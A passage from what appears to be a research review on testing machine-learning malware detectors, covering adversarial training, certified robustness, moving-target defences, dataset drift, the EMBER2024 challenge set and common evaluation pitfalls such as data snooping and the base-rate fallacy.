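The two studies above test hardened detectors on malware collections. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) also tests its detectors on new uploads to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, where attackers upload malicious packages hoping developers will install them. The detectors are tree models, including gradient-boosted trees, whose inputs include how often a package calls security-sensitive functions.

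The altered packages hide text such as web addresses, rename items, add useless code or write function calls in a different form. A query attack combined these changes, using the detector's score to choose among them. The table gives recall at an FPR of 1% on a public collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless packages, averaged over five training/test splits.

| Detector | Unaltered packages | Altered packages |
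|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, adversarially trained | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Adversarial training raised recall on altered packages by 62 points without worsening results on unaltered ones. Montaruli and colleagues ran the attack again on the hardened model, so its 86.8% recall does not come from recognising the particular altered packages in its training data. They call the training and test sets independent for this reason. But the attack could use only the kinds of change included in training, so the result measures resistance to a familiar attack. They did not test any kind of change that the training had left out.

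Some of the detector's features count patterns that the attack produces, but they hardly affect the result. Adversarial training raised recall on altered packages from 14.0% to 85.9% even with an earlier feature set that lacks these features and some other additions.

The benefit was much smaller on packages from PyPI. Over 80 days in late 2024, Montaruli and colleagues collected 122,398 releases, of which 354 were malicious. At an FPR of 1%, the original model caught 242 malicious packages and the hardened model caught 246. The hardened model caught six more of the packages that used hiding techniques and two fewer of the others. Only the hardened model caught 12 of the packages and only the original caught another eight, a difference that could be due to chance.

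The amount of altered malware in the training set also mattered. Montaruli and colleagues tried ten amounts, from 10% to 100% of the altered packages, and kept 20% because it did best on these releases. It was the only amount that beat the original model. The other nine caught between 146 and 239 packages, and using all the altered packages gave the worst result. The 20% model's lead of four packages therefore comes partly from choosing the best of ten results on the same data.

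A later collection gives a fairer test because the 20% setting was already fixed. Among 216 malicious packages from 37 days in spring 2025, the original model detected 147 and the hardened one 153. When both also trained on the earlier PyPI releases, they detected 167 and 180. Adversarial training probably helps a little on real uploads, but far less than the 62-point gain on packages altered for the test. Both models also had much lower recall on PyPI than on the public collection, so the training did not solve the larger problem of new packages that differ from the old ones.

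### Training on synthetic variants

If training on attacks teaches a detector those attacks, training on a wider range of variants might teach it more about the malware. *Phantomware* tries this without making any files. It works on the 128 numbers by which a trained MalConv represents each file just before the final verdict. The method takes the numbers $g$ of a harmless file and moves them towards a malware family:

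$$\tilde m = g + \alpha\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ points from the selected harmless files towards the family, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two, and $\alpha$ is a random value between 0.1 and 1. $\tilde m$ represents a malware variant that looks almost harmless. The method trains only the last layer of the network on these variants, so it needs few samples and little time.

The main experiment imitates a new malware campaign. For each of 57 families, MalConv was trained on only five files from that family, plus all the other families, and then tested on the family's ten newest files. It caught 510 of the 570 test files. The method then added 50 synthetic variants for each of the 23 families with missed files, which raised the total to 558.

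The test used 1,961 samples that 11 kinds of attack had generated against the original MalConv. The retrained model caught 1,886 of them (96%). This is a transfer test, because no attack used the retrained model's scores or gradients. Retraining had not changed the feature layers, so an attacker with access to the new model would only need to find a way around its last layer.

The FPR also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Lowering the original MalConv's threshold would have caught more malware. It might have caught many of these samples, since the attacks counted a file as evading once its score fell below 0.5. Comparing the two models at the same FPR would show how much of the 96% comes from the synthetic variants. The experiment did not check that the altered files still worked.

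*Phantomware* also retrained MalConv on real adversarial samples from the 11 attacks. Results on new variants were similar for most families but worse for five, and the FPR exceeded 10% for three. The choice of attack mattered more than the number of samples. In one family, MalConv had caught only one of the ten test files. It caught all ten after retraining on five samples with an enlarged header, but only four after retraining on 49 samples with content inserted between sections. The paper attributes this to the diversity of the samples, which is plausible but hard to establish with ten test files per family.

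Preparing the real samples took about 655 minutes per family, while preparing the synthetic ones took about six. But the hardened model was never tested against an attack that adapted to it, so its robustness is less well established than the time savings.

### What a certificate guarantees

A detector that withstands every attack a tester runs may still fail against another. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the detector's verdict on a given file. The usual methods for certifying malware detectors use smoothing, which classifies many partial views of the file and takes a vote.

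In chunk-based smoothing, the detector cuts a file into pieces of fixed size, classifies each piece separately and takes the majority verdict. If an attacker's changes touch at most $k$ pieces, each of those can at worst switch its vote from malicious to harmless, which reduces the lead by two. With $n_m$ malicious votes and $n_h$ harmless ones, the verdict cannot change as long as

$$n_m - n_h > 2k$$

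A file of one million bytes might be split into 200 pieces of 5,000 bytes, with 130 pieces voted malicious and 70 harmless. Changing a piece can flip its vote, which cuts the lead of 60 by two, so the verdict holds if the attacker changes up to 29 pieces. Overwriting one continuous block of 140,000 bytes touches at most 29 pieces, so the verdict holds whatever the new bytes are. The guarantee does not cover 30 changed bytes in 30 different pieces.

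Insertions cause more trouble because they add votes. Adding 300,000 bytes to the end creates 60 new pieces, and if all of them vote harmless, the vote is tied at 130 each. Inserting a single byte at the start shifts the boundaries of every piece, so all 200 votes could change and the guarantee no longer holds.

Randomised smoothing can handle insertions. In one version, the detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy at random with probability $p$, and classifies what remains. Suppose an attacker inserts $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, a copy loses all of them, and what remains is then a random copy of the original file. If a share $q$ of the original's copies would vote malicious, at least $p^r q$ of the altered file's copies must do so too. A majority for "malicious" is certain as long as

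$$p^r q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The detector estimates $q$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. Even in the best case, when every copy of the original votes malicious, the limits are small:

| Share of bytes deleted | Bytes left from a one-million-byte file | Largest insertion covered |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 68 bytes |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 692 bytes |
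| 99.983% | about 170 | about 4,000 bytes |

To guarantee its verdict against an insertion of about 4,000 bytes, roughly what one of the smaller attacks in EXE-Bench adds, the detector would have to delete all but about 170 scattered bytes and still recognise malware. For a megabyte, it would have less than one byte left on average. Deleting that much would ruin recall on unmodified malware, so a useful detector cannot guarantee robustness to large insertions. The certifiable models in EXE-Bench faced attacks that could add megabytes, and their robustness scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.62.

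Lowering the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict extends the guarantee. If votes from 10% of the copies were enough, a detector that deletes 99% of the bytes could cover up to 229 inserted bytes instead of 68. But more harmless files would also reach 10%, so the FPR would rise.

Testers can report certified recall, the share of malware files that the detector flags and is guaranteed to keep flagging after any change of up to $r$ bytes. Worst-case recall against attacks of that size is at least the certified recall and at most the recall measured under any one of them. If certified recall is 60% for insertions of up to 68 bytes and the strongest attack tested at that size leaves recall at 85%, worst-case recall is between 60% and 85%. It may be well above 60%, because the guarantee also covers changes that would break the program.

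Against additions of any size, the stronger guarantee comes from the detectors described earlier whose score never falls when content is added.

### Detectors that change models

A moving-target defence uses several models and changes which one answers, or replaces the models after a set number of queries. The idea is that an attacker cannot adapt a file to a detector that keeps changing. If the defence picks model $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, its expected recall under attack on a fixed set of altered files is

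$$R = \sum_k \pi_k R_k$$

where $R_k$ is model $k$'s recall on those files. This is an average, so it can't exceed the recall of the best single model on the same files. The benefit comes from the attacker's uncertainty about which model will answer. A file that evades one of three equally likely models gets through a third of the time, but a file that evades all three always gets through.

An attacker who can resubmit a file is more likely to evade detection. If the defence picks a model at random for each submission, a file that evades one model in three has an 87% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. However, each failed attempt may alert the defender, and resubmitting the same file doesn't help while the defence keeps the same model.

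*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tests several of these defences on Android and Windows data. The attackers did not know that the target switched between models. Earlier transfer attacks had used one or more neural networks as surrogates. Rashid and Such used different kinds of models as surrogates and submitted a sample only if it had evaded a fixed share of them, because a sample that evades many different models is more likely to evade whichever one the defence uses to classify it.

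In a revised version of the paper, Rashid and Such report that their new transfer and query strategies raised evasion by more than 50%, and that evasion exceeded 90% in some cases. In their list of contributions, however, they give the gain as up to 50% over earlier strategies. They don't specify in either place whether they mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If evasion started at 40%, a 50% relative increase would bring it to 60%, while a rise of 50 percentage points would bring it to 90%.

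Rashid and Such achieved high evasion rates with surrogate models trained on the target's predictions for 100 files or fewer. Attackers who had the target's own training data did not always do better, possibly because a defence's predictions reveal more about how it behaves. The predictions also let attackers work out how some defences classified files and, in some cases, recover important settings that the defences relied on keeping secret.

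These attacks changed lists of features and reversed any change that would be invalid on the platform. Rashid and Such describe this check as only a minimum for keeping the malware working, so evasion with real files could be lower.

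## Do crafted samples predict results on real evasive malware?

In the PyPI study, adversarial training helped far more on packages altered for the test than on packages that attackers had uploaded, so a detector can improve on crafted samples without improving much on real malware.

A tester who alters a known file to fool a particular model has the original, so they can measure how far recall falls. Malware that got past deployed antivirus products rarely comes with an earlier version to compare it with. Its authors may have disguised it, or it may have been new, and a tester can't tell which from the file alone. Recall on such files counts as clean recall because no tester altered them, even though they are harder to detect than most malware.

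### Files that every engine missed at first

Joyce and colleagues collected files of this kind for EMBER2024. The dataset contains 3,238,315 files that first reached VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. It has 50,500 files from each of the 64 weeks, half malicious and half harmless, in six formats: 32-bit Windows programs, 64-bit Windows programs, .NET programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The first 52 weeks form the training set (2,626,000 files) and the last 12 form the test set (606,000). The other 6,315 files are the "challenge set".

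The labels come from the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's results within 24 hours of its first submission and again at least 90 days after it. They labelled a file harmless if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if at least five engines with no known business ties to each other did. They discarded files that met neither condition, and skipped any file that nearly duplicated one already chosen from the same week.

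A file entered the challenge set if no engine flagged it at first but a scan at least 30 days later labeled it malicious. Such files are rare, so Joyce and colleagues took them from all 64 weeks, including the training period. They kept these files, and near-duplicates from the same week, out of the training and test sets.

A tree model trained on all six formats has a recall of 94.48% at an FPR of 1% on the ordinary test set. For the challenge set, Joyce and colleagues report ROC AUC (the AUC used earlier) and PR AUC (roughly the average precision across all levels of recall) instead of recall at a fixed FPR. Every row of the table uses the same 303,000 harmless files.

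| Malicious files tested | Number | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from the training set | 2,709 | Not reported | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The drop in PR AUC overstates how much worse the model does on the challenge set than on the test set, because precision depends on the proportion of malware in each set. At an FPR of 1%, the model raises 3,030 false alarms on either set. Even if it caught 94.48% of the malware in both, its precision would fall from 99% on the test set to 66% on the challenge set. By ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on that proportion, the chance that a harmless file scores higher than a malicious one rises from 0.3% to 4.6%.

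The challenge files are harder for the model to detect than malware from families it has never seen. The test in the new-families row has even less malware than the challenge set, which should lower its PR AUC, yet its PR AUC is far higher. The model's recall on the challenge set at an FPR of 1% is unclear, since the two scores are compatible with any value from about 13% to 96%. Joyce and colleagues released the features and the trained models, so other researchers can calculate the exact figure.

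The loss is largest on files other than Windows programs. The same model's ROC AUC falls from 0.9878 to 0.7804 on PDF files and from 0.9726 to 0.8700 on Android apps, but only from 0.9981 to 0.9662 on 32-bit Windows programs. Only 696 of the 2,568 features apply to these other formats, and the training set has fewer examples of them.

### What the challenge set leaves out

Joyce and colleagues selected the challenge files because the engines missed them, so the engines' first-scan recall on the set is 0%. A new detector that catches 40% of the files may not be better than those engines, which may catch many other files that it misses. A model that relies on the same evidence as the engines will also tend to do badly on this set.

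The selection also leaves out malware that the engines never detect. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from experts' technical reports, includes samples of one family, Gigabud, that no engine flags, while more than 42 engines flag every sample of another, Cookiethief. Under EMBER2024's rules, an undetected Gigabud file would count as harmless, and a correct detection would be scored as a false positive.

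Other malware never reaches VirusTotal. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026), who work for the security company CrowdStrike, mention samples that they know existed for months or years without appearing on any such service. Security companies' installed products may also have caught files that the same companies' engines on VirusTotal missed.

Even so, the challenge set is valuable because it includes malware that no researcher designed. Low recall on it shows a real weakness in the detector, but the percentage doesn't estimate the share of all evasive malware that the detector would catch.

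### When age looks like evasion

Drift can produce a fall in recall that looks like successful evasion. Malware authors write new families and change old ones, and harmless software changes too, so a model trained on older files gradually becomes less accurate. If $R_0$ is recall on malware from the training period, $R_t$ is clean recall on later malware and $R_a$ is recall on the same later malware after alteration, then

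$$R_0 - R_a = (R_0 - R_t) + (R_t - R_a)$$

The first bracket is the loss from drift and other differences between the two sets of files, and the second is the loss from the attack. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from its training period, 70% of unaltered malware from two years later and 60% of those later files after alteration. Comparing 60% with 95% gives a fall of 35 points, but the attack caused only 10 of them. In an extreme case, the 2018 model missed more than half of Košťál and Jureček's family set before any alteration.

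Drift is probably not the main reason the challenge set is hard. Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the newest training file. The other 88% date from the training period.

To measure drift, a tester has to train on older files and test on newer ones. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed how much this can change a result, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They first used ten-fold cross-validation, a common method that mixes files from all dates, splits them into ten parts, and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They then trained on the 2014 apps and tested on those from 2015 and 2016.

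| Detector | F1 with dates mixed | F1 with dates in order |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid detects malware by modeling the order in which an app calls system functions. Mixing the dates of training and test files inflates the scores because the training files then include close relatives of almost every test file, including relatives that did not yet exist when the test file appeared. A detector in use does not have this advantage.

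Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Harmless and malicious test files must come from the same period. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by a system function that only newer apps use.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share that users meet, which they put at about 10% for Android.

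The share of malware in the test set mainly affects precision and F1. A version of Drebin trained on mostly malicious apps had an F1 of 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.94 when 90% were, with no change in recall.

They also proposed a single score for performance over time, the area under time:

$$AUT = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k+1)+f(k)}{2}$$

where $f(k)$ is the F1, or another measure, in month $k$ of $N$. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, Drebin scored 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network that uses Drebin's features 0.64. Drebin did better than the network in the first few months, so the better choice depends on how often the operator retrains. Retraining is no complete cure, since the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may still perform unevenly over time.

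### A smaller effect on Windows files

The loss can also be far smaller. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares a fixed model with one retrained monthly on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. The threshold was set on the training data with a target FPR of 0.1%.

| Month | Unchanged: recall | Unchanged: FPR | Unchanged: recall on new families | Retrained: recall | Retrained: FPR |
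|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 70% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| Jan 2020 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 78% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| Feb 2020 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 75% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 96% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| Jul 2020 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 94% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| Sep 2020 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 89% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

The unchanged model's recall fell by less than two points in ten months. In February 2020 it caught more malware than the retrained model, but it flagged 0.62% of harmless files, six times the target. Changes in harmless software can therefore raise the false-alarm rate while recall stays stable, so a test over time should report both recall and the false-alarm rate for each month.

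Time-ordered tests also need reliable dates. Every Windows program has a compile date in its header, but nothing ensures that it is correct. In the EMBER2024 training set, Raff and Kapoor judged the compile date "obviously bad" for 24% of harmless files and 45% of malicious ones, for example because it was zero or later than the file's first appearance. Sorting the test files by compile date put a random pair in the right order only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The date of first submission to VirusTotal is safer, though the file may have existed earlier. The collection dates that come with a dataset may also be wrong. Ponte and colleagues found that 45% of the files used to compute their score over time first reached VirusTotal after the stated date.

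### One detector on five sets of files

A detector can lose recall on unseen files even when they are no newer than its training data. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues at the Polytechnic of Porto trained tree models on the 2018 EMBER files combined with BODMAS. They trained a second group on the same files plus ERMDS, a set of about 106,000 Windows files from 2022 built to test detectors against obfuscation (changes that make code harder to analyse). Each detector combined the scores of two models trained on separate halves of the data.

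The table shows recall at an FPR of 1% for the same design throughout, gradient-boosted trees that use 384 of the EMBER features.

| Test files | Trained without ERMDS | Trained with ERMDS |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training collections | 97.50% | 96.90% |
| TRITIUM, malware found in 2022 | 96.28% | 95.96% |
| INFERNO, malware made with attack-simulation tools | 86.47% | 86.18% |
| SOREL-20M, files from 2017 to 2019 | 35.46% | 6.04% |
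| ERMDS, obfuscated files | 9.36% | Used in training |

The age of the files does not explain this pattern. Recall barely fell on TRITIUM, which is more than a year newer than the newest training file. According to the study's table, SOREL-20M ends in April 2019, before collection of the BODMAS files began. Vieira and colleagues attribute the losses partly to changes over time, but for SOREL-20M, a different source of files or differences in feature extraction are likelier causes. The study does not separate these causes. If someone had altered the SOREL-20M files before testing, a tester without the 35.46% baseline might have attributed most of the loss to the attack.

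The result on ERMDS shows how badly a detector can do on types of obfuscation that its training data lacks. The tested detector's ROC AUC was 55%, close to guessing. Its F1 was 83.73%, but a detector that flags every file would get about the same score if 72% of the files were malware. That is the share in ERMDS if the study's table has swapped its counts of malicious and harmless files, and the low ROC AUC is hard to explain otherwise.

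Training on obfuscated files did little harm on most of the sets but greatly lowered recall on SOREL-20M. The best model of any design detected 54.64% of that malware when trained without obfuscated files and 25.40% when trained with them. Vieira and colleagues suggest that obfuscated files make each class more varied and reduce the difference between malicious and harmless files.

The benefit is harder to measure, because the models trained on ERMDS were not tested on any other set of obfuscated files. They scored 96.90% on the mixed held-out files. If those files had the same mix as the training data, that score would mean the models caught at least half of the obfuscated malware among them. This resembles the result for hardened detectors, which resisted the attack they had trained on, and it does not show how well the models would detect malware obfuscated in other ways.

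Vieira and colleagues also report recall at an FPR of 0.1%, but some of these figures depend on very few harmless files. INFERNO has 1,432 harmless files, so an FPR of 0.1% allows one false alarm. On that set, the trees' recall was 81.91% without the obfuscated training files and 45.15% with them, but one or two harmless files could have caused that gap.

### Packed files

Packing, one kind of obfuscation in ERMDS, compresses or encrypts a program's code, which is then unpacked when the program runs. The packed file contains a small unpacking routine and a block of random-looking bytes, so a static detector often can't read the original code, the text strings or most of the list of imported functions. Legitimate developers also pack programs to make them smaller or to protect their code from copying.

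Because of this, a model may learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. The results in *Bytes to Threats* fit this explanation. Its detector, a transformer that reads raw bytes, has an overall FPR of 1.94%. Most packed or encrypted files have an entropy between 7 and 8 bits per byte, where 8 is the maximum. On files in this range, the detector missed only 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the harmless files. Few users would accept that many false alarms, and a stricter threshold would lower the near-perfect recall on these files.

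Many adversarial tests leave out packed files. Changing a packed program can stop it from unpacking its code, and the tester then can't easily tell whether the attack or the packing broke it. EXE-Bench and the Android tests of DroidBreaker both excluded packed files to avoid such failures, so their results apply only to unpacked malware.

In EMBER2024, 99,235 files, about 6% of the malware, have a tag naming a packer. The true share of packed malware is probably higher, because the tags come from the names that antivirus engines give to malware, and many of those names don't mention a packer.

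Packed malware could be easier or harder to detect than a test on unpacked files suggests. A detector that treats all packed files as suspicious will catch more of it, while one that relies on imports or strings will catch less. A tester can find out which by reporting clean recall separately for packed and unpacked malware, and by including packed harmless files when setting the threshold. Without those harmless files, a detector that flags every packed program would score very well.

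### Do real attackers optimise?

Even a test with well-chosen files may simulate attacks that no real attacker uses. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research on attacks has drifted away from practice. On the poster for the paper, they write that "abundant real-world evidence" indicates that attackers use simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who computes gradients to craft real-world attacks.

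The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues does not settle the question for malware files. The material published with their case studies consists of 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and data from a 2021 contest on phishing detectors, and phishing pages are far easier to change than programs. An analyst who finds an altered file also usually can't tell whether its author chose the changes by optimisation, trial and error or habit, so failing to find an attacker who uses optimisation is weak evidence that none exists.

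*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are practical against network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the systems are not built to answer their queries, and the features are too closely linked to change freely. Many malware detectors also have hidden gradients and closely linked features, but they are easier to query, because an attacker can install an antivirus product on their own machine and test files against it.

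An attacker can search for a version that evades detection without computing gradients, as the query attacks in EXE-Bench do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using the gradient step in the paper's own attack. Apruzzese and colleagues' claim therefore counts against treating white-box attacks as typical, but it gives little evidence about whether real attackers could make the same changes. In the tests on commercial engines described earlier, random changes did better than generators trained against a research model, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that simple tactics can be enough.

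Another reply is that a test against an optimising attacker is meant to anticipate later attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It describes new attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, although those seven had made standard gradient attacks fail. Malware authors have little reason to use methods that take more effort until detectors stop the easier ones.

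The look-ahead argument justifies worst-case tests as a check on how much recall a detector could lose, not as forecasts. If a detector keeps 80% recall against a thorough search over some set of changes, an attacker who picks from the same changes by hand should not do much better than the search. If recall drops to 5%, the detector has a serious weakness, but real malware may never exploit it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that adversarial examples are only one method available to attackers. A detector that passes every such test may still fail in other ways, for example against packed files or new malware, which attackers can produce without any search.

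Researchers could measure whether crafted samples at least rank detectors in the same order as real evasive malware does. Ponte and colleagues ranked 30 detectors on altered files, and Joyce and colleagues tested their own models on the challenge set, but neither team tested the same detectors on both. Running the EXE-Bench detectors on the challenge set's 4,868 Windows files, at an FPR of 1%, would show whether those that resist crafted samples also catch more of the malware that antivirus engines missed. Joyce and colleagues cannot distribute the files, but they released code for downloading them from VirusTotal. The EXE-Bench detectors were trained on files from 2017 or earlier, so a fair comparison would first retrain them on the EMBER2024 training set.

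## Which testing mistakes give misleading results?

Some of the errors above, such as choosing a threshold from the test results, are common throughout security research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) looked for ten pitfalls in 30 papers from four leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. The shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), gives the same counts. The shares below leave out papers that had a pitfall only in part or acknowledged it.

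| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the system will meet | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that is not available in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the security problem | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings or thresholds depend on the test set | 10% |
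| Inappropriate baseline | The paper lacks a comparison with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate measures | The score hides something that matters in use, such as false alarms | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | The paper neither tests nor discusses practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attackers who target the model itself | 17% |

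Every paper had at least three pitfalls, counting partial ones. Two reviewers read each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt, so the counts are probably low. But only six of the papers are about malware detection, and the selection was not random.

### Test files that resemble the training files

Data snooping includes trying out features on the test files, mixing files from different dates, and cleaning the data in ways that would be impossible in practice. Arp and colleagues say that files with uncertain labels must stay in the test data, because removing them makes the test easier. Joyce and colleagues left such files out of EMBER2024. Testers can't score a file without a reliable label, but they can report how many files were dropped.

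Related files cause a similar problem. A random split usually puts near-copies from the same malware family in both the training set and the test set. If a share $d$ of the test malware has a near-copy in the training set, the measured recall is

$$R = d\,R_{\text{near}} + (1-d)\,R_{\text{new}}$$

If near-copies of training files make up 40% of the test malware, and a detector's recall is 99% on those and 70% on the rest, its overall recall is 81.6%. A company that faces only new malware would get 70%. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because changing one byte makes a file count as different.

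Adversarial tests can also leak training data into the test set, because one original can yield dozens of altered versions. If a tester alters the files before splitting them, a hardened detector may be trained on some versions of a file and tested on others. The tester should therefore split the originals first, by malware family if possible.

Arp and colleagues measured how copied code affects programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code. They used entries from a contest in which 204 people each solved the same eight tasks. Most contestants pasted a personal template into every entry, including code that the entry never used. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also retrained the methods without that code, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below its original level. The models could learn something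 about style, but had relied on the copied code when it was available. Malware detectors may rely on shared code similarly, though the size of the effect could differ.

### Shortcuts that an attack can expose

A detector can also learn where its training files came from. In AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps, most of the harmless apps come from Google Play, while much of the widely detected malware comes from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained a linear model on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets. They then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play.

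| Features and measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Drebin, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Opseqs, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| Opseqs, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

Accuracy barely moved because harmless apps outnumber malware ten to one. A model that flagged nothing would score about 91%.

In one detector, the web address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. An attack that adds harmless-looking addresses could exploit this, and the resulting low recall would be an accurate measurement for that model. But the weakness would come from the choice of training files, so training on malicious and harmless apps from matched sources might remove it without changing the detector's design.

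### Staged attacks that are too easy to spot

A laboratory attack can also be more conspicuous than a real one. Arp and colleagues examined recorded traffic from a small network that included a simulated malware infection. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of neural networks, takes 115 measurements of each packet and caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted the packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6%. Counting was enough because the attack caused so much traffic, whereas a real attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

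Altered malware can be easy to spot when it all comes from one generator. A tester who reports that a hardened detector catches 95% of such files should also try a simple rule on them, such as flagging any file with an unusually large overlay. If the rule catches as many at the same false-positive rate, the 95% figure is weak evidence that the detector recognises malware.

Ponte and colleagues call ordinary test scores useless on their own for judging a detector's robustness and stability over time. Researchers can make a laboratory test more realistic without deploying the detector by testing over several months and at several thresholds, as Li and colleagues did.

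### Rare malware and many false alarms

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare malware is. If $\pi$ is the share of files that are malicious, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Among a million files, suppose 1,000 are malicious and the detector has an FPR of 1%.

| | Malware flagged | False alarms | Precision |
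|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recall of 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Recall under attack of 36% | 360 | 9,990 | 3.5% |

Even before the attack, about 11 in 12 alerts are false. The attack more than halves the number of malicious files caught, but total alerts fall only from 10,890 to 10,350, so analysts probably wouldn't notice the attack from their workload. For half the alerts to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

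The 3.5% precision applies only if every malicious file has been altered. If attackers alter one in ten, recall across all the malware is 84.6% and precision is 7.8%. The share of altered files also affects whether a defence helps overall. Suppose hardening raises recall under attack from 36% to 70% but lowers clean recall from 90% to 87%. At the same FPR, the hardened detector catches more malware overall only if attackers alter more than about 8% of it.

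The extra false alarms can matter more. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared a plain neural network for Android apps with PAD-SMA, an adversarially trained network with a second network to detect altered inputs. When PAD-SMA treated every suspicious app as malware, its FPR was 10.43%, against 3.13% for the plain network. On the million files above, PAD-SMA would raise about 73,000 more false alarms and catch 13 more pieces of unaltered malware. The test set held roughly equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, so accuracy fell only from 97.38% to 94.43%.

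### Attacks that don't try hard enough

High recall under attack can mean that the attack was weak. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran seven attacks on PAD-SMA and on AT-MaxMA, a network adversarially trained on a mixture of attacks. The table gives the evasion rates for five of these attacks when there was no limit on the number of features they could change.

| Attack | Plain network | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
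|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 100% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 100% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| Mimicry | 99.81% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| σ-zero | 100% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
| σ-binary | 100% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

Testing only with CW would make PAD-SMA look more robust than AT-MaxMA, while testing only with PGD-ℓ1 would make AT-MaxMA look more robust. CW did badly because it makes many small fractional changes, while an Android app either has a feature or doesn't. Rounding the changes to 0 or 1 undid much of the attack. σ-binary, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed for binary features, evaded both defences more than 94% of the time. In an earlier evaluation with 15 attacks, the evasion rate against PAD-SMA was below 16.55%.

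Using a single budget can mislead in the same way. These are the rates for σ-binary at three limits on the number of changed features:

| Defence | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

AT-MaxMA is clearly better at the two lower limits, and PAD-SMA is slightly better without one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting results over a range of budgets. It suggests searching for the smallest budget $\epsilon_i$ at which each file evades, which gives recall at any budget $\epsilon$:

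$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\epsilon_i > \epsilon\right]$$

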